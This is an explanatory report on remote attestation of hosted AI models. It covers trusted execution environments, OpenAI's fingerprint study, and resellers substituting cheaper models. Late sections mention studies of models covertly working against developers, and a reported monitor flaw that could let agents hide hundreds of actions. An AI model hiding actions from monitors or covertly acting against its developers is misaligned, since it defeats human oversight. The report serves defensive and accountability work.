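# Remote attestation of the security posture of hosted AI models

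## What remote attestation proves, and what a hosted model's security posture consists of

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. Companies can use it to keep unpatched laptops off their networks, and device makers can use it to release a secret only to a machine in an approved state. Now that graphics processors (GPUs) have the necessary hardware, it can also cover a hosted AI model, which runs on a provider's servers and which clients reach through a network interface (API) or an app.

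A client of a hosted model sends a request and receives an answer and a model name. The name is a string that the provider's software writes into the response, so it does not establish which weights (the numbers that training produced) computed the answer, which program ran them, which filters the text passed through, or whether the machine had its security patches. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of language models sold as services, describes the interface as the customer's only way to see what the provider served and charged for. Only seven of those studies address whether customers get the model and the bill they contracted for. Resellers and gateways add another party whose claims the client cannot check.

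The word "attestation" is also used more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a guide by the American research institute, uses it for documents in which a company records a model's approved uses for annual reviews and regulators. Unlike remote attestation, which relies on a key inside a chip, such documents rely on somebody's word.

### Six layers of posture

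Security posture is the state of everything that protects a hosted model and its users. It has six layers, each of which can change while the model name stays the same.

| Layer | What belongs to it | A change the client would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Chip, firmware, patch level, debug settings | The processor lacks the fix for a published flaw |
| Serving software | Operating system, inference program, gateway, logging | Two customers share a cache, and one can guess the other's prompts from response times |
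| Model identity | Weights, fine-tuning, number format | The provider rounds 16-bit weights to 4 bits to save memory |
| Safeguards | Filters, classifiers, system prompt, usage rules | The operator turns off an output filter at busy hours |
| Test record | Evaluations and attack exercises, with their results | The published results belong to last month's weights |
| Organisational controls | Who may change the service, read its logs or hold its keys | One engineer can release a new build without review |

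The layers depend on one another, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, illustrate. Zhou and colleagues report that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden questions. That result applies only to the prototype tested, so a client who wants to rely on it has to know that the same classifiers, in front of the same model, screened the client's own request. An improved version added 23.7% to the cost of inference (running the model to get an answer), which gives an operator short of GPUs a commercial reason to switch the classifiers off. Most clients wouldn't notice, because they never trip the filters.

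### Hashes, signatures and a protected place to run

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same string. A few dozen characters can therefore identify several hundred gigabytes of weights. The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature for a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that text. A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key. Certificates form chains, in which each key certifies the next.

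With these tools alone, a provider could publish the hash of one model and sign a statement that it is running that model while actually running another. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving inference mathematically, objects to signed receipts because the signer is the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. The signature therefore has to come from something the provider does not control.

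Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to fill that gap. A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can sign statements about that program. The isolation holds even against the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Intel's older SGX design protects part of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on attesting generative models, points out that this lets an ordinary operating system run inside without being rewritten.

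The signing key traces back to the chip maker. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine. For CPUs, *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attestation key derived from a secret in the machine's hardware and certified by the maker under its own root certificate. This is the root of trust, the key or component on which belief in the evidence depends. *FlashProve-Next* notes that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's root keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

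The key signs measurements, which are hashes of the code or data loaded into a TEE. Useful measurements begin at start-up. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF's) description of how remote attestation works, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a device that starts in stages. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting that, so a tampered stage is recorded before it can run.

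Processors can keep such records in registers that software may extend but not overwrite. To extend a register is to compute

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. A malicious program that loads late cannot work its way back to the value the register would have had without it. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft format by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, list four extendable registers for a TDX virtual machine, along with a measurement of its initial contents and a free field of 64 bytes.

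Boot measurements don't automatically cover the model's weights, because a server usually loads them after the operating system has started. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash in every later attestation. Another signed statement binds the model, the inputs and the fixed system prompt to the output. The weights' hash is only as trustworthy as the program that computed it, so that program must also be measured.

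### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a clinic wants to send a patient's letter to a hosted model. The provider has published two reference values, the measurements a verifier expects if the approved software is running. They are 7c3e for the serving image (operating system and inference program together) and d902 for the weights. These hashes are invented and only four characters long; real ones usually have 64 or more.

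1. The clinic's program opens an encrypted connection and computes the hash of the server's connection key, b6d0. It then sends a nonce, a fresh random number: 58f1.
2. Inside the TEE, the serving program writes the nonce and the hash of its own connection key into the free field. Its 64 bytes have room for 32 bytes of each.
3. The processor adds the measurements, and the machine signs the whole. On a TDX machine this takes two moves. The processor first seals the report with a code that only the same machine can check, and a separate Intel component then turns the report into a signed "quote" that anyone can check.
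4. The clinic's program checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values. Intel also lists the patch level of the TDX components among the things to check here.
6. It compares the nonce and the key hash with the ones it noted in step 1.
7. If everything matches, it sends the letter.

On Monday everything matches. That night the operator adds a line to the serving program that copies each prompt to a disk outside the TEE, then restarts the server.

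| Check | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | valid | valid |
| Nonce sent / nonce returned | 58f1 / 58f1 | e27a / e27a |
| Connection key seen / key in evidence | b6d0 / b6d0 | b6d0 / b6d0 |
| Serving image, expected 7c3e | 7c3e | **1f86** |
| Weights, expected d902 | d902 | d902 |
| Outcome | the clinic sends the letter | the clinic sends nothing |

Tuesday's evidence is fresh, comes from a genuine chip and shows the right weights, but a single mismatched value, 1f86, is enough for it to be refused. That value doesn't show what changed, and a harmless bug fix would have caused the same refusal. A provider that updates its software every few days therefore has to publish new reference values just as often.

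The nonce stops the operator from answering on Tuesday with a copy of Monday's evidence, which would contain 58f1 instead of e27a. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a matching nonce shows that the machine signed the evidence after receiving the number, but that the values in the evidence may have been measured at start-up.

Including the connection key in the attestation evidence ties that evidence to the client's connection, provided the key stays secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack this prevents, in which an attacker diverts the client to their own server, reads the request there and relays it to the genuine service. The client receives a correct answer and may even have seen a valid certificate and valid evidence, but the two belonged to different endpoints. If an attacker steals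 a long-lived key, evidence that endorses the key can still match a connection to the wrong machine, so the paper's system, TLSLatch, attests the temporary key material of the current connection.

A client has to check the evidence before it sends the letter, because afterwards it is too late to withhold it. The client also has to act on the result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, points out that logging attestations where nobody looks at them does nothing for security.

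### The roles in RFC 9334, passport and background check

The clinic's program did all the checking itself, but few clients will want to maintain lists of firmware versions and revoked certificates. The architecture in *RFC 9334*, known as RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), therefore divides the work among several roles. The attester produces evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result. For a hosted model, the attester is the provider's server and the relying party is the client. An endorser, usually the chip maker, certifies the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One organisation may hold several of these roles.

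Birkholz and colleagues describe two patterns for exchanging evidence and results. In the passport pattern, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to any number of clients. In the background-check pattern, the server sends its evidence to the client, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result.

The passport model is attractive for a provider with millions of clients because one appraisal serves them all, each client needs only the verifier's public key, and the details of the evidence are not widely shared. Limiting access to those details has some value, since a list of firmware versions helps an attacker choose a target. But a stored result goes out of date, and using a nonce from each client would defeat the purpose of storing it. Timestamps are an alternative, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected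 area and therefore untrusted. RFC 9334 also allows "epoch IDs", values that a distributor sends out periodically and that many parties can use at once.

The background-check model requires more traffic than the passport model but gives the client more control. The client can have its own nonce included in the evidence and take that evidence to a verifier it trusts. In the passport model, the provider picks the verifier, so a client who doubts the provider has to consider how independent that verifier is.

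### Why a GPU model needs evidence from two processors

Large models do their arithmetic on GPUs, and a report about the CPU's virtual machine does not establish the GPU's state. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 as far as its closed design allowed. Code and data are unencrypted in GPU memory while the chip works on them, and an operator can try to load other firmware, change the security settings or tap the link between CPU and GPU. The protected mode defends against this by using signed firmware, blocking access to most of the GPU's memory, and encrypting traffic over the link.

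GPU evidence alone is not enough either, because it covers the GPU's firmware, driver and settings, while the serving program and the hash of the weights belong in the CPU's evidence. Intel (2026) states in the documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of such machines, treats the CPU as the trust anchor.

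The GPU part of the procedure resembles the clinic's. A verifier inside the protected virtual machine fetches a chain of five certificates and replaces the root with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it requests the GPU's signed report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash, and compares the hashes with approved values downloaded from NVIDIA for that driver and firmware version. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

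A remote client needs attestation results for both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes these as a TDX quote over the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report. In Intel's published sample result, the entry for one GPU gives driver version 590.48.01 and firmware version 97.00.D9.00.35, with debugging disabled and secure boot on. The entry describes the platform layer, and none of its fields identifies an AI model.

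Intel's service checks the CPU evidence itself and by default forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, the client gets no result at all. A local verifier removes part of that dependence, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the approved measurements and often runs the check. RFC 9334 permits this arrangement, which leaves the client without an independent check of the GPU.

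The CPU and GPU reports must also come from the same machine, or an operator could pair a sound CPU report with a report from some other GPU. The draft by Kostal and colleagues therefore requires the client to release its secrets only if every component is trustworthy and bound to the rest. The draft assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed, so adding one requires a new attestation. It also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them, but a model too large for one GPU often depends on that connection. Blackwell systems can encrypt NVLink traffic, which the proposed format does not account for.

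### The same code is not the same as good code

Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. If image 7c3e had from the beginning contained the line that copies prompts, Monday's checks and every later check would still have passed.

A hash is informative when it can be traced to source code that somebody has examined. A reproducible build provides this link by using a fixed recipe (the same compiler, the same library versions, no embedded dates) that turns given source code into the same bytes on any computer. If an auditor reads the source, builds it and gets the hash 7c3e, a client that later finds 7c3e in the evidence can conclude that the program that started was built from the source the auditor read. Without a reproducible build, the client has to take the provider's word that the hash came from that source.

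Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a gateway that relays requests to model providers and whose code users can verify. The trusted code on its data path is 851 lines long. A user, or the user's coding agent, audits the source, reproduces the build, pins the resulting hash, and then accepts only attestation evidence that contains that hash. In a trial, the team planted ten violations in the code. One commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This is encouraging for small programs, but AEGIS forwards text and runs no model. An inference server, with its operating system and GPU drivers, is vastly larger.

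Much of that stack is also closed-source. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU kernel module is the only open-source component in NVIDIA's protected mode. For the rest, a client has the vendor's signature and reference value, which together show that the firmware is authentic but not that it is free of vulnerabilities.

When customers cannot rebuild software themselves, the Trusted Computing Group suggests two alternatives. The vendor can undergo one thorough audit on which all its customers rely, or it can publish the programs it deploys and enter them in a transparency log, a public, append-only list. Apple, for example, publishes the software of its private AI cloud for inspection. A log makes it hard for an operator to deploy a special build, such as one ordered by a government, and hide it afterwards, but it does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the programs.

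Weights are a harder case because they have no source code to read. A matching hash shows that the server loaded the same file as last week, or the one an evaluator tested. Evidence of how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon has to come from the test results. Attestation can link those results to the loaded weights if the evaluator signs a result that includes the hash of the tested weights. It can also cover safeguards if they run inside the measured image or if, as in *Trusted Model Environment*, the evidence includes the system prompt.

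Remote attestation does not measure organisational controls, such as who may approve a release or how many people hold the signing keys. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud* that ordinary attestation evidence certifies which code is running but not where, although physical access to a machine makes further attacks possible. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found none adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself and has the means to subvert the mechanisms.

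A commercial provider is a less formidable opponent, but attestation still depends on its cooperation. Zhou and colleagues found that clients could not adopt any of the ten cryptographic or hardware defences against a dishonest provider on their own. Clients cannot switch on the provider's TEE or check its evidence unless the provider gives them access.

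## OpenAI's system_fingerprint field and what the large model interfaces return today

Ansari surveyed four large model interfaces in 2026 and found none that gives clients such evidence. The nearest substitute is `system_fingerprint`, a short string in the responses of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI says it represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with" and suggests using it to spot changes that might make answers less repeatable. The string is unsigned, so a client has to trust OpenAI to report it accurately. A stable fingerprint would still be useful, because a client who saw the same value in March and May could assume that its March tests still applied.

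In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested the field and found that clients can't rely on it in this way.

### Names that stay attached to one system

In ordinary software, a security finding refers to something fixed. A CVE entry, the public record of a known vulnerability, lists the affected versions of a program, which do not change after release. In Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, some names are more permanent than others. Git computes a commit hash from the content itself, so the hash always refers to the same content. A tag marks a release, but its owner can move it, and a branch is meant to move. A model name such as gpt-4o behaves like a branch, whereas OpenAI documents its dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as fixed snapshots.

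Ristea and Mavroudis write r(i; c) for the configuration that a client reaches through the name i in circumstances c, such as a particular time, region or account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if

r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

where s is a single configuration. A configuration includes whatever may materially affect the behaviour under test: weights, system prompts, retrieved documents, filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. A name fails if it leads to configurations that differ materially.

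A safety claim is "bound" if the name it uses for the system is stable wherever and whenever people mean to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system somebody tested, but nobody can find that system again. Suppose one team reports that a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and a month later another team counts 80 refusals. If the name is stable, either somebody made a mistake or the two teams measured differently. If it isn't, the model may have changed, and neither team can find out whether it did.

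In April 2025, OpenAI released a training update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within four days, keeping the model's name the same throughout. The update gave too much weight to short-term user approval, which made the model unusually agreeable. Users could not tell which version they were talking to, and researchers who had evaluated the model days earlier did not know whether their results still held.

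The consequences were more serious for Grok, xAI's model. In late December 2025, reports emerged that it could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Without this information, a regulator cannot confirm that xAI fixed the system that produced the images.

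### What 69,600 fingerprints showed

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, about two batches a day per name. They kept everything on the client's side the same: the prompt, the account, the data-centre address, the seed for the model's random choices, and a temperature of zero, at which a model picks its most likely next word.

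| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable model name, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints in two months. If the fingerprints have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two responses drawn at random match with probability Σpₖ², which cannot exceed the largest share. For gpt-4.1 the largest share is 7.2%, so at least 92.8% of such comparisons would find different fingerprints, and a real change of weights would be lost among the false alarms.

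Since nothing varied on the client's side, the cause must be on OpenAI's, though not necessarily in the weights. A provider spreads its requests over many machines, which can differ in hardware or in the version of the serving program while all loading the same model. OpenAI has not published exactly what the string means, and Ristea and Mavroudis report only the strings, not whether the answers changed with them. By their own definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and a new string doesn't establish that. Their conclusion that none of the six names resolves stably enough therefore goes a little further than their data. The data do show that a client cannot use the field to tell whether the configuration has materially changed.

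The string does not seem arbitrary, though. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, as expected, since OpenAI documents that the name points to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other name. Either the fingerprint depends partly on the model, or OpenAI runs those snapshots on separate groups of machines.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose attestation as one remedy. Their other remedy, probing a model from outside, works without the provider's help but yields only probabilities. Attestation could distinguish between components that the fingerprint combines. On Tuesday, for example, the clinic's evidence showed that the serving image had changed but the weights had not. But if OpenAI's machines run as many configurations as the fingerprints suggest, the company might have to publish hundreds of reference values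 for one model name, or make its machines more alike.

OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the company's newer Responses interface doesn't have it. The sample GPT-6.2 Astra response in the older interface's documentation contains an identifier, a creation time, the model name, the answer, token counts and the service tier, but no fingerprint.

### What four providers sign

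Ansari's survey covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock, and is based on their documentation as of 22 May 2026.

| Interface | Trusted hardware the company rents out | Attestation with a model's answer | Signed parts of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | Nitro Enclaves, for CPU programs | none | none of its own |
| Anthropic | none documented | none | reasoning blocks |
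| Google Vertex AI | confidential virtual machines and an attestation service | none | reasoning and tool calls |
| OpenAI | none documented | none | none; the interface checks the format of tool calls |

The gap is clearest at Google. A customer can rent a confidential virtual machine, have Google's service attest it, and even run Vertex AI's notebook environment on it, but gets no evidence about the machine that handles a call to Gemini through Vertex AI. Ansari concludes that product decisions, not missing technology, are holding attested inference back, and estimates that a regulator could require it within two or three years. That estimate largely leaves out the engineering and commercial obstacles a frontier provider would face.

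Ansari left Microsoft Azure out of the survey, reasoning that its OpenAI service is OpenAI's product inside Microsoft's enterprise controls. This makes sense for most of the survey's twenty mechanisms, but less so for attestation, which depends on who runs the machines.

The signatures in the table can easily be mistaken for attestation. Some models reason before they answer, and Anthropic's interface returns this reasoning in blocks, as full text, as a summary or as a signature alone. When the conversation continues, the client's program sends the blocks back with the next request, and Anthropic checks the signature to verify that its model produced them. Google is stricter, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request with an error if a required signature is missing.

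So the provider is checking the client, which is the reverse of what a client needs. Ansari says the signatures protect a conversation's continuity and integrity, and treats proof that an outsider could check as a stronger form that nobody has deployed. Ansari rated the weaker form ready for use today, but a second rater, who independently scored a sample of the mechanisms, rated it one step lower. Anthropic's signatures also work across Anthropic's own interface, Bedrock and Vertex AI, so a valid signature doesn't show whose machines did the reasoning.

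Other parts of the interfaces give clients some information about posture, but no proof. Anthropic lets a client choose between processing in the US and processing anywhere. Ansari points out that such settings concern where a request enters and travels, not the hardware it ran on. Anthropic also returns a special stop reason when it refuses a request, but without that stop reason, the client cannot tell whether a filter approved the answer or was not switched on. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have offered tools for evaluating models, but none signs the results, and OpenAI scheduled its tool to shut down on 30 November 2026.

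### Certificates, system cards and embedded assessors

In place of evidence from the machine, providers offer documents and the judgement of outside experts.

| What providers offer | Layers of posture it covers | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and ISO certificates | Organisational controls, and procedures for the platform and serving software | Gradually, until the next yearly audit |
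| System card | Model identity, safeguards and test record at release | At the next change to the weights, system prompt or filters |
| Embedded assessors' reports | Test record, internal safeguards, some organisational controls | When the company changes the system they examined |

Anthropic, for example, lists a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is its counterpart for AI. These documents cover the organisational layer, so a provider with perfect attestation would still need them.

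The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes such an audit in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which call for an independent assessment at least once a year. Auditors should check that the assessment covers the deployment infrastructure and any major change, such as a new model architecture. For secure development, they inventory the provider's models and check a sample for records of threat modelling, adversarial testing and patching. They also verify that the provider signs its weights and validates them before deployment. A provider that follows the guidelines therefore already signs its weights, but the guidelines have the auditor check the signing, not the client.

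A system card is the developer's account of a model, with its test results and safeguards, at the time of release. It gives far more detail about behaviour than a certificate does. But it refers to the model by name, and as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the name doesn't specify the configuration, so later readers can't check that the service still matches the card.

Embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, are newer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow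 redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of three tiers, needs approval to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to a White House accord in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*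 describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

All this could teach the public a lot about how OpenAI builds its models, but it is less useful to a client who wants to know what answered a particular request, because OpenAI has directed these first assessments at models in training and in internal use. Critics also consider the access too limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

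These agreements also use the word "attestation", but in the looser sense of a statement by the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

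An earlier pilot shows how quickly such findings become outdated. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. No hash would have revealed this, which is a good argument for giving outside evaluators access. But they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI then told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. The public summary, published on 22 October, described the system as it had been at least three months earlier.

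Large frontier developers in Illinois will be legally required to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Yearly audits could miss a change to a hosted model as brief as the GPT-4o update that caused so much trouble, which lasted four days.

### What standards and laws require

Providers are not breaking any rule by withholding evidence of what they run, at least none in the frameworks that Zhou and colleagues reviewed in November 2026. The 120 studies in their survey comprise 52 attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences. They also gave a precise meaning to the idea that a customer gets what it paid for. They call this service integrity, and it has two conditions, which must hold for every request x:

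D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x)).

M\* is the model in the contract and S is whatever serves the request. D measures the difference between their probability distributions over complete answers, and the contract sets the tolerance ε. In the billing condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) actually used, π is the published price and c is the amount charged.

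The fingerprint study left open whether a changed fingerprint means a significant change in the model's answers. The tolerance ε addresses this by allowing for the small numerical differences caused by different hardware and request batching. All 223 fingerprints of gpt-4.1 could belong to configurations within ε, in which case its customers lost nothing. Rounding the weights so coarsely that the answers shift beyond ε would be a breach, even if the fingerprint stayed the same.

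If a provider charges $10 per million tokens, a request that uses 500 visible tokens and 5,500 hidden reasoning tokens should cost 6 cents. If the provider falsely reports 6,500 hidden tokens, it charges 7 cents, and the customer can't detect the overcharge because they see the same 500 tokens either way.

Zhou and colleagues compared this definition with seven groups of standards and regulations:

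- the OWASP list of top risks for language model applications;
- MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks;
- the Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy and testing guide;
- the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute;
- ISO 42001;
- the EU AI Act;
- China's rules for generative AI services.

None of them requires a provider to let its customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is right. Several address supply chains, but they are concerned with malicious files or third-party components that reach the provider from outside, not with dishonesty by the provider itself. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and it requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A developer could meet both requirements without giving customers any way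 to tell which model they are using.

The review does not cover US state laws. Ristea and Mavroudis describe California's SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" of an AI system. That would help with a change like GPT-4o's if the developer judged it substantial, but the client would still have only the developer's statement, with no way to check it against the running service. Ristea and Mavroudis see a similar weakness in the EU AI Act, which treats an audit as informative until somebody declares a change.

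One reason for the gap may be that researchers have seldom considered the provider a possible adversary either. Zhou and colleagues survey 70 attacks and measurements and count six in which the adversary is the provider or an intermediary. Only two of those six concern an adversary misreporting what it serves. They say that their collection is incomplete and that its counts for little-studied subjects are lower bounds.

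Defences against the provider are more common, at 20 out of 50, but a customer acting alone can use few of them. Fourteen need the provider's cooperation, including all that rely on cryptography or special hardware, and most of the cryptographic ones are far from practical. Of eight protocols that hide the customer's input during inference, researchers have demonstrated two on models with at least 7 billion parameters, and one of those, PUMA, takes about five minutes per token.

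That leaves six defences that a customer can adopt without anyone else's cooperation. Five of them disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt before it leaves the customer's computer, which protects some private details but doesn't help check which model replies. The sixth, model equality testing, tests this by comparing samples of an interface's answers with samples from the weights the provider claims to serve.

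## Substituted models and what a client can detect from outside

Shadow APIs are third-party services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often for less than the developer charges and in countries where the developer does not sell. The reseller supplies the credentials and does not disclose where it sends requests, so customers have good reason to test what they receive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*, using model equality testing and behavioural fingerprinting.

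The team found the shadow API services through research code. Among papers from two 2024 conferences, 92 projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until it found no new services. It identified 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

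Between September and December 2025, the team audited three of the 17, labelled A, E and H, chosen for their popularity, public access and range of models. The team tested eight models on each, 24 endpoints in all, and used the developers' own interfaces as the reference.

### Fingerprints and equality tests

Black-box tests for a substituted model compare many answers from each service, because a single pair of answers can differ even when the model is the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how model APIs give varying answers to one prompt even at a temperature of zero.

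Behavioural fingerprinting identifies a model from its responses. LLMmap, the tool that Zhang and colleagues used, sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a vector, and reports the known model whose vector is closest.

Model equality testing doesn't name a model. It tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. If x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, and k measures how alike two answers are (for instance, the number of positions at which they have the same token), the distance between the sources is

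D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over many pairs. If both sources serve the same model in the same way, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and D² is zero.

Suppose a client asks for a coin toss, and the genuine model answers "heads" 70% of the time while a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the cheaper model, and also for one answer from each model. D² is then 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

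Even an honest service will rarely produce a D² of exactly zero when the number of answers is limited. To judge whether a value is suspiciously large, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes D², and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

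### What the shadow APIs returned

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test, meaning that their answers were closest to those of some other model. Three more matched the right model, but at an unusually large distance. These are some of the failures:

| Sold as | Service | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering |
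| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |

The equality tests rejected 40 of 66 comparisons, each covering one model, one service and one set of questions.

Chance doesn't explain these numbers. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones, or fewer than one in 24. The equality test flagged nearly 5% of honest endpoints and missed 19% of substitutions.

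The names of the substitutes are less certain, because LLMmap returns the closest model in its database even when none is a good match. Services A and E, identified as GLM-4-9B, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33%, so A and E were probably running something else. The reported replacement of GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 is also doubtful, since it would be unlikely to save a reseller money.

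Zhang and colleagues write that a difference in behaviour shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but does not identify the cause. They use the term "deceptive model claim" only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they make no claim about the operator's intent.

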